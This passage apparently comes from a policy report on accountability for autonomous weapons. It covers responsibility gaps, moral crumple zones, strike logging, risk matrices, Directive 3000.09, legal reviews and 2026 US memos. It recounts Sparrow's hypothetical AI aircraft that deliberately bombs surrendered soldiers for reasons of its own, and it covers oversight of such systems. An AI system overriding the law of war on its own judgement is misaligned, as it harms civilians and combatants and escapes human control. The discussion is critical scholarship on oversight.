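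For the example weapon, limits are therefore a good substitute for supervision when the commander knows the area well and little is likely to change, and a poor one otherwise. Limits can also make supervision more effective where the radio link works. For example, if the munitions must wait at least 30 seconds between dives, the supervisor never has to check two pictures at once.

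## Establishing who answers for unlawful harm

Suppose one of the example weapon's munitions destroys a bus and kills six passengers. Their families may want someone to explain what happened, someone to go to prison and someone to pay compensation. These could be three different parties, or nobody, because each form of responsibility has its own requirements.

### Five forms of responsibility

| Form | Who answers | What it requires |
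|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | A person | Enough knowledge and control to make blame fair |
| Individual criminal liability | A person | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | A subordinate's crime, control over the subordinate, reason to know of the crime, and failure to prevent or punish it |
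| State responsibility | A state | Conduct by the state's forces or officials that breaches its international obligations |
| Civil liability | A person, company or government | Usually carelessness or a defective product, and a court that can hear the claim |

One strike can meet some of these requirements and not others. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel and paid the families, but it charged nobody with a crime because its investigators concluded that those involved did not know they were firing on a hospital. People chose the target and fired the guns, so weapons under full human control can also cause terrible harm that the authorities do not treat as a crime.

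A state can be responsible even if nobody intended to break the law. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. But liability requires a violation, and a civilian's death does not by itself prove one, because the law tolerates some incidental harm and, in the view of many lawyers, some reasonable mistakes.

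### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a claimed situation in which a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea for learning machines in general. His argument has four steps:

1. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does.
2. This is fair only if that person can predict the machine's behaviour.
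3. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that keeps learning will behave.
4. Society must therefore give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap.

The third step hardly applies to the example weapon, because its software does not change in flight. The commander can predict that the munitions will hit about five vehicles by mistake, but not which ones.

The best-known argument about weapons is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It does this without any malfunction and for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the machine does it.

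1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Sparrow considers this the least respect we owe our enemies, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns later. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
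3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence its actions without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.
5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

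Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He objects to weapons that make such deaths typical, including anti-personnel mines.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and that the same may hold for an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks the commander is no longer responsible only when the machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values. The example weapon has neither, and Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons. He is therefore warning about much more sophisticated machines, although people often apply his argument to munitions like the example weapon.

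Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the problem into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The distinction is useful because a remedy may close one gap and leave another open. For example, a minister who explains the bus strike to parliament provides some public accountability, even if nobody deserves punishment.

### The legal version

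Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, examines criminal liability for weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. A machine cannot form a criminal intention, and international courts try only human beings. The person who launched the weapon would be directly liable only if they intended a crime, such as killing civilians.

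Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility, but Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles. A subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. The commander must have had reason to know about it, which judges have taken to mean having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime, but nobody can punish a machine, and its attacks may be too fast to stop. Finally, the commander must have had effective control, which a broken radio link could remove.

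If a soldier commits a war crime without warning, a court can still convict the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, Human Rights Watch expects a period in which the weapon could repeat the same unlawful act before anyone knows enough to be liable. It also asks whether an unlawful act by one machine would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. In the case of the example weapon, one such act should put them on notice about all the munitions, because they run the same software. But a commander may never hear about an earlier wrong strike.

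Several of these obstacles arise only from treating the weapon as a subordinate. If it is simply a weapon, the commander is the attacker, and the court will ask what the commander knew and intended. Human Rights Watch thinks this would change little, because the user is unlikely to have foreseen the civilian casualties.

The commander can expect about five wrong strikes per mission, so "nobody could have foreseen it" would be a poor defence. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, people can intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in 2003, when it convicted the general Stanislav Galić and held that recklessness could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the crime.

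**Civil claims.** The families could sue, but Human Rights Watch expects most such claims to fail, even in the United States, where courts have a reputation for favouring plaintiffs. The US government is immune from many claims about policy choices, wartime combat and events abroad. Because of this immunity, relatives of the passengers on the airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes could not sue the government. The manufacturer of the air-defence system was also immune.

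Even without immunity, the families would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a fault, because brakes that work as designed don't fail. But a weapon may kill civilians even when it works as designed, so the deaths alone wouldn't prove a defect.

The relatives of the Iranian passengers did better when Iran took up their case. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

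Another option is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. Human Rights Watch objects that this is not accountability, because it would not punish anyone or deter future harm. It is right about punishment, but the payments might still deter harm. If a government had to pay $200,000 for every wrong strike, the example weapon would cost it about $1 million per mission in compensation. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would save $900,000 per mission, giving the government a good reason to buy a better sensor.

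### Is launching the weapon enough?

One reply to Sparrow is that commanders answer for deciding to use a weapon whose behavior they cannot foresee or control. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) develops this reply using Sparrow's own comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller reply that when the Lord's Resistance Army sends abducted children to kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible.

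They also compare the commander to someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets them drive alone. The learner can nearly drive, but that does not excuse the person who handed over the keys.

This reply is convincing when the commander knows that the weapon is not good enough. It is harder to apply when the commander has a favourable test report but the munitions attack cranes, which nobody had thought of.

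Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an autonomous system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, because the law of negligence requires a person to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it will happen. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963. Workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. Similarly, a commander can foresee that the munitions might hit civilian vehicles without having thought of cranes in particular.

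It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe the harm. If the description is "hitting the wrong vehicle", the harm is foreseeable on every mission, however careful the commander is. The victim's family would therefore also have to show that the commander failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is usually a matter for civil courts, so this argument would rarely lead to a prison sentence.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance. This reduces the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the person has volunteered. The family would also know who is responsible. But a general who promises to take the blame does not form a criminal intention by doing so, so the promise would not be enough for a conviction. It might end the general's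 career, and that risk could be quite a strong incentive to ask hard questions before the launch.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke assigns responsibility to the whole chain of command instead of one volunteer. Each person answers for their own contribution, such as approving the weapon or choosing the search area. This is closer to how armies work, but each person's share of responsibility can be too small to punish.

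If no individual is at fault, the state may still have to answer for the harm. That could be enough for a family that wants compensation and an official admission. It does much less to deter the people who made the decisions, because taxpayers pay the compensation. The judges at Nuremberg insisted on punishing individuals for this reason, writing that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities".

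### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller also question whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is at fault, and if it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is at fault. But if the engineer built the bridge properly and it is destroyed by a flood expected only once in 300 years, the deaths are tragic but nobody is to blame. The extra money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

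They apply the same reasoning to weapons. Regulators should set a required level of reliability, engineers should meet it, and commanders should use the weapon only under the approved conditions. Anyone who fails in their task is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their job, nobody is to blame for civilian deaths that fall within the permitted error rate.

This depends on the permitted error rate being fair to the people at risk, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller explain what they mean by fairness with an imaginary population of 20 million, an example they partly borrow from the philosopher James Lenman.

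| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce the risk unevenly | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives but makes a million people five times more likely to die, and those people could reasonably reject the shift. The uneven reduction leaves nobody worse off. Autonomous weapons would be acceptable for the same reason if they removed the risk to attacking soldiers and also reduced the risk to civilians on the other side.

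Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The weapon must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. In the earlier comparison, the example weapon hit five wrong vehicles and the artillery hit ten, so the weapon would meet the first condition if artillery were the alternative. It would fail the second if the radio link worked, because the same munitions with human approval hit only one wrong vehicle.

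This is a good test for a regulator, but it has two weaknesses. First, commanders may use a weapon more often if it puts none of their soldiers at risk. Three missions with the example weapon would produce 15 wrong strikes, more than the one artillery attack they replaced would have. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a similar worry about going to war too readily but do not resolve it. Second, no one can tell from a single strike whether a weapon has exceeded its permitted error rate. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug, since one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug causes them too often. Doctors can at least count hallucinations, but an army may never learn about most of its wrong strikes.

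Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that we do not normally assume that someone is responsible for every event. Sparrow could agree and still say that the bus passengers' relatives deserve more than a statistic as an explanation. The two positions are compatible if the state can explain who chose the permitted error rate and why.

### The nearest human

Besides the risk that nobody will take the blame, there is a risk that the wrong person will. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, notes in its summary that this can happen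 accidentally or on purpose.

A common example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's automated system failed to identify her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from crossings. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame. But the car drove itself almost all the time, and her employer had chosen to rely on her attention.

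Experiments suggest that the public reacts in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary accidents in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made a mistake, they blamed the machine less.

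An operator who did nothing wrong might therefore escape blame. But after a disaster, investigators can nearly always find something the operator could have done better, and the second pattern then applies.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz presented people with a dilemma in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child. 72% of people were comfortable morally judging an AI that made the decision, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. Those who did judge the machines mostly thought the machines should do the same thing as a human pilot, but blamed them differently. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. Both experiments used imaginary cases and members of the public, so they are weak evidence of what a military court would do.

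Operators may also feel less responsible than they are. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe this as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm. The operator may take less care before the strike as a result, yet still receive most of the blame for it.

### The bus and five people

An investigator can work out who should answer for the strike on the bus by asking what each person knew and what they could have changed. Suppose first that the strike was one of the sensor's ordinary errors.

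| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The 0.5% rate | Made the munitions attack only vehicles transmitting radar signals, which would have cut the rate to 0.05% but missed half the launchers |
| Tester | The 0.5% rate was accurate | Warned that in heavy traffic most strikes could be wrong |
| Approving official | The test report | Limited the number of other vehicles allowed in the search area |
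| Commander | The test report, and that the area held about 1,000 other vehicles and five launchers | Chosen a smaller area, another weapon or no attack |
| Operator | The order and the launch settings | Questioned the order, but not recalled the munitions |

There is no responsibility gap here, because the commander had all the numbers needed to expect about five wrong strikes. If the commander did the calculation and launched anyway, the decision needs a strong justification. If a wrong strike kills two people on average, the commander was accepting about ten civilian deaths to destroy 4.5 launchers.

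It is less clear whether that is a crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental civilian harm, so a court would have to consider what the launchers threatened. It would also have to decide whether mistaken strikes count as incidental harm, or whether a weapon that is wrong more than half the time makes the attack indiscriminate.

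Now suppose the commander never did the calculation, because the report said only that the weapon was "99.5% accurate against non-targets". The commander was careless, but much of the blame shifts to the tester and the approving official, who had months to notice that the phrase was misleading. The developer is less to blame, because it built what the contract asked for and disclosed the rate. So is the operator, who had the least information and the least choice.

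Next, suppose an enemy hacker caused the strike by getting into the munitions through a maintenance connection and changing the target profile so that the munitions would attack buses.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The connection still had its default password | Changed the password before delivery |
| Tester | Found the password and reported it | Very little |
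| Approving official | Read the report, but approved the weapon with a repair due in six months | Delayed approval, or kept the connection locked until the repair |
| Commander | Nothing about the weakness | Nothing without a warning |
| Operator | Saw a software warning that had also appeared before most exercises | Stopped the launch |

This time the hacker had a clear criminal intention, because they deliberately used the munitions to attack civilians, but they may be unknown or in another country. Among those on the side that launched the munitions, the developer and the approving official are the most to blame, because both knew about the weakness and had time to fix it.

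The operator is in the moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure. They were the last person who could have saved the passengers, and the log will record that they dismissed the warning. But if the same warning had appeared 30 times before without any harm following, most operators would have dismissed it. An investigator who looks no further than the operator will punish one sergeant and leave the default password in every other munition.

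If competent testers had searched for weaknesses and found none, it might be unfair to blame anyone on the launching side. The hacker would still be responsible, and so would the enemy state if the hacker worked for it. The launching state could argue that the strike was not its own, since the enemy controlled the choice of target. That argument is much weaker if the launching state's officials knew about the password.

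### Logs, traceability and investigation

An investigator can answer these questions only if someone kept the records. Traceability means being able to follow a strike back to the software, data and decisions behind it. Negotiators removed traceability from the draft UN text, but armed forces can still require it themselves.

Before launch, the army can easily record the software version, the target profile, the search area and the time limit, along with who approved each and what information they had. Without that information, a signature shows who decided but not whether the decision was reasonable. Officials should also record the warnings they rejected.

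*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every AI system under at least one identified legal person and checking its actions against encoded legal rules as it operates. The bus passengers' families could learn from a register whom to ask, but not whether that person had done anything wrong. The automatic check would be less useful for the example weapon, because software that had misclassified a bus as a launcher would apply the rules for launchers.

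Records from the flight are harder to keep, because each munition destroys itself when it attacks. Before diving, it could send a short message with its position and sensor readings, but the enemy might jam the message or use it to locate the munition. The munitions make an average of 9.5 strikes per mission, so if 60% of the messages got through, investigators would have readings for an average of 5.7 strikes.

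If the sensor readings survive, investigators can run them through a stored copy of the approved software. If the copy also identifies the bus as a launcher, the strike was probably due to an ordinary error or to someone deceiving the sensor. If it doesn't, the munition was probably running different software, which suggests tampering or a faulty update. This test works even if nobody can explain how the software reaches its decisions, but the army has to keep the copy and the logs where an intruder cannot alter them.

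Logs help only if someone investigates. Human Rights Watch expects governments to resist outside analysis of their weapons by citing state secrecy, and an army that investigates itself has an interest in blaming the operator or the enemy. An independent investigator with access to classified records would be more credible. Some countries' air forces already separate safety inquiries from disciplinary ones so that witnesses can speak openly, although this can leave families with fewer answers.

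Armed forces can test their records before any real accident. They could give investigators the logs from 20 simulated wrong strikes, including a few caused by intrusions, and see how often the investigators identify the right cause and the people who could have prevented it. This would measure traceability, which is only part of accountability, since investigators may correctly identify an official whom nobody then questions.

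There is no accepted measure of accountability as a whole, comparable to a false acceptance rate. Suppose that 100 missions produce 500 wrong strikes. The army learns about 100 of them, establishes the cause of 40, and makes a named person answer for 30. The accountability rate could truthfully be given as 75% of the strikes the army explained, 30% of those it knew about, or 6% of all wrong strikes. The victims' families would probably choose the last figure, but the army could not calculate it because it knows about only 100 of the strikes.

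## How governments use the analysis to approve weapons

Governments have to approve, restrict or reject a weapon while some of its risks are still uncertain. In the United States, engineers assess the weapon's safety, senior officials review its autonomy, and lawyers check whether its use would be legal. None of these procedures sets a maximum number of wrong strikes.

### Who may accept a risk

American engineers follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, then look up the combination in a risk matrix.

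| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage. In the standard's example figures, "frequent" means a probability of at least 1 in 10, "probable" at least 1 in 100, "occasional" at least 1 in 1,000, and "remote" at least 1 in 1,000,000. Anything rarer is "improbable".

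The level of risk determines who may accept it. A programme manager, who runs the purchase of one weapon, can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees several programmes, and High risks go to the top acquisition official of the army, navy or air force. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, quotes the standard's rule that a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Nobody in this process represents the people in the 1,000 other vehicles. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than expected, someone has to accept it again.

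The matrix works well for hazards such as battery fires, because engineers have records of past fires and a good idea of the damage they cause. The example weapon's ordinary errors are also easy to rate. At least one wrong strike per mission is almost certain and could kill someone, so the risk is High.

The answer is less clear if engineers improve the sensor and cut the false acceptance rate to 0.05%. A wrong strike is then "remote" when measured per vehicle, and the risk is Serious. But a mission still has a 39% chance of at least one wrong strike, so measured per mission it is "frequent" and the risk is High, which means a different person must sign off on it.

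Assessors can also lower the risk level by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. A 1 in 500 chance of attacking some unfamiliar kind of vehicle would be rated High. If the assessors list cranes, drilling lorries, fire engines and farm machinery separately, at 1 in 2,000 each, they get four Serious risks, none of which reaches the top official.

The matrix works worst for rare disasters. Suppose a shared fault could make all 12 munitions fail, and estimates of the chance range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per mission. The risk is High at the first figure and Serious at the second. If an optimist puts the chance below one in a million, the risk is only Medium and the programme manager can accept it. Confirming the optimist's estimate by testing would take about three million missions without a failure.

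The severity scale is also a problem. Its top category starts at a single death, so a strike that kills one driver belongs in the same column as a strike that starts a war. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows finer distinctions. One of its example bands covers one to ten deaths, counting injuries as fractions of a death, so a matrix with further bands could separate a strike on a van from a strike on a full bus. But its example likelihoods are per year on one site, which suits an ammunition depot better than a munition crossing an area of 100 square kilometres.

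Using numbers instead of words does not make up for missing evidence. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation, compares risk assessments based on descriptions such as "remote" with those based on calculated probabilities, and treats each as suitable for some situations. A calculated probability is better when there are enough failures to count, but it may only make a guess look precise when nobody has seen the fault occur.

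MIL-STD-882E addresses part of this difficulty. Engineers cannot estimate the probability of a software failure from historical data, so the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Software that controls dangerous hardware, with nobody able to intervene, gets the most demanding checks, including analysis of its code and in-depth safety tests. Risk analysis changed the rule here, because the standard requires more work where nobody could measure the likelihood of failure. The approach is less helpful for an opaque target profile that the software learned from images.

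### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The matrix deals with hazards one at a time, while Directive 3000.09 addresses whether the Pentagon should develop and field an autonomous weapon at all. The directive first appeared in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

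To address unpredictability, the directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and a search for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. This rule would help when a munition detects that it has left its search area, but not when false signals from an enemy cause it to register the village below as inside that area. The testers would have to check whether the munitions can detect such signals.

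The directive makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it requires the standard of testing to match the possible consequences of a mistake. That is sensible, but the directive does not say how low the error rate must be, so two honest reviewers could still disagree about whether the example weapon is good enough.

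To reduce vulnerability, designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack. Testers must repeat their cyber tests as the weapon develops, and AI must withstand deception as well as intrusion. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour discovered in use. This is in some tension with the need for security, because a maintenance connection that lets engineers remove a fault from every munition in a day could let an intruder add one just as fast.

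The requirement for human judgement covers both planning and using the weapon. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that training and interfaces have worked in demonstrations, and that trained operators can easily see what the weapon is doing and how to switch functions on and off. For munitions that nobody can recall, the most important interface is the planning screen. It should show the commander that five wrong strikes are expected before launch, while the commander can still use that information.

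The directive is weaker on accountability. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and personnel remain responsible for the use of AI. Designers must use data and methods that others can audit. These rules would help someone investigating the strike on the bus, but they do not specify whether the tester, the approving official or the commander should answer for it.

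### Which weapons need senior review?

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

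| If the Pentagon proposed a new weapon like this | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship | No | An operator supervises it, and it attacks incoming missiles |
| A drone that homes on the pilot's chosen vehicle | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Harpy looking for any radar of one type | Yes | It chooses its own target within a class |
| The example weapon | Yes | It searches by itself, and its purpose is not exempt |

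The exemption for weapons like Phalanx covers supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. The exemption fits the evidence fairly well, since this use has the longest record. But it depends on the intended use rather than a measured error rate, and the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were used for much the same purpose.

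Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. Horowitz, who co-wrote the research on automation bias and was then a Pentagon policy director, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber capabilities. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

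A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". Moving the example weapon from the desert to a port city would almost certainly require one. Monthly retraining of its target profile is harder to judge. Each change might look small, but after a year the software could behave quite differently from the version officials approved.

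Reviewers must verify that the example weapon's design "accounts for risks to non-targets", in line with what commanders intend. The outcome is uncertain because the directive allows them either to accept five wrong strikes when the launchers threaten many aircraft or to insist on human approval of each attack.

Outsiders also know little about how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, seven years after the directive created it. The review may have discouraged risky proposals, developers may have designed weapons to be exempt, or the Pentagon may have kept the results secret. These explanations have different implications for whether the review reduces risk.

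The best evidence of a link between risk analysis and this directive is that Scharre worked on both. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes him as the former leader of the group that drafted the 2012 version. His report on operational risk came four years later, so it cannot have shaped that version, but both address the probability and consequences of failure. It is harder to tell whether the report influenced the 2023 revision, because the 2012 version already contained most of the language about risk.

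### What a legal review can check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding. The lawyers must consider domestic as well as international law, and they also review modifications of existing weapons.

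Lawyers can check whether a treaty bans a weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They usually assess its normal, expected use. They cannot decide in advance whether each future attack will be proportionate, because that depends on what the commander expects to gain and whom the attack might harm.

When lawyers review a rifle, they can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon's sensor and software help distinguish targets from civilians, so lawyers reviewing one need its test results and an estimate of how many ordinary vehicles will be present where it will be used.

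Governments could then approve the weapon with conditions. If commanders may use it only where they expect five launchers and no more than 100 other vehicles, the sensor will correctly accept 4.5 vehicles per mission and wrongly accept about 0.5. About 10% of the strikes will be wrong, compared with 53% in the original area. No treaty specifies whether either rate is lawful, but the restriction is much more useful to a commander than a certificate saying that the weapon is legal.

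A legal review depends on the evidence available to the lawyers. If nobody tested the munitions against cranes, the lawyers cannot discover the problem by studying the law. This gap is more serious because, as Boothby points out, commanders may assume that their state's weapons are lawful. A commander may therefore take the lawyers' approval as a sign that someone has checked for such problems.

Government lawyers normally review weapons in private. Secrecy protects details that an enemy could exploit, but also makes it hard to find out how often lawyers reject or restrict a weapon. A written review still helps accountability inside the government, because an investigator can see who approved the weapon and which test results they had.

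### The overdue directive and the new doctrine

The rules for senior review may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, covers AI across the national security agencies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a new directive had emerged by 4 December. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest known version, though the Pentagon may have written a replacement without publishing it.

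The memorandum's section on "assurance" calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference, which covers much of unpredictability and vulnerability. According to Edwards's summary, its section on "accountability" prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, so it would not help the families of the bus passengers find out who was responsible for the strike.

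The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the updated directive could radically change the American approach. Targeting doctrine has already changed. The April 2026 revision, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV republished, says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

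A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future threats. If so, analysis influenced the doctrine, but the document is not public, and the spokesperson did not say which exercise led to which change. The revision also expanded the guidance on reducing civilian harm. It came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. It is unclear whether lessons from that war influenced the text.

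### Counting delay as a risk

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force that coordinates defences against drones. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

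Counting the harm from delay makes sense in principle. Suppose enemy drones kill an average of 0.2 people a month at a base, and a safety review would hold up a new defensive gun for three months. The delay would lead to 0.6 deaths on average. Suppose also that the gun has a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden fault that would make it shoot down a light aircraft with four people aboard, and that the review would certainly find the fault. Skipping the review would then lead to 0.2 deaths on average, so the base should not wait. If the aircraft were an airliner with 100 people aboard, skipping the review would lead to five deaths on average, and the base should wait.

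Officials must estimate both risks to compare them, but the memorandum gives them more reason to worry about the risk of refusing approval. They must explain every refusal, while ExecutiveGov mentions no duty to explain an approval. A corrected version dated 5 November goes further, requiring officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A week spent fixing a dangerous fault would therefore be recorded in the same way as a week lost to slow paperwork.

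The September memorandum also calls for lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the required information. Ten days could be enough if the tests are complete and the weapon is simple. If the tests left out snow or civilian aircraft, the lawyers will have little time to ask for more, so a lot depends on which information counts as required. Under the November version, the legal adviser of the task force trying to speed up fielding passes completed reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel.

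The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This should prevent much wasted work, but the services may need a review to find out whether a change creates a new risk, as the F-22's problems crossing the International Date Line showed.

These memoranda use the language of risk analysis, but the published accounts include no estimate of how many people the old delays harmed or how many faults the old reviews caught. Without such estimates, the claim that risk analysis supports the new rule is only an assertion. Hegseth had taken the same view of military AI in January, when he argued in a speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

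### Who will do the checking?

Rules about testing and monitoring reduce risk only if someone follows them. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examined the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme, which Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to follow. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The office in charge had filled three of ten posts, and its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

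GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including software that recognises targets. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is encouraging. But it is worrying that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, because a weapon that needs senior review cannot be fielded without a monitoring plan. The sample was small (ten projects out of 378), some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

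Senators have proposed putting more of these checks into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would legally require the directive's review process and prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

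The draft is more specific about human control than the directive. It would require systems to let an operator supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The example weapon might not meet these requirements, because nobody can supervise it beyond radio range and each munition destroys its own records.

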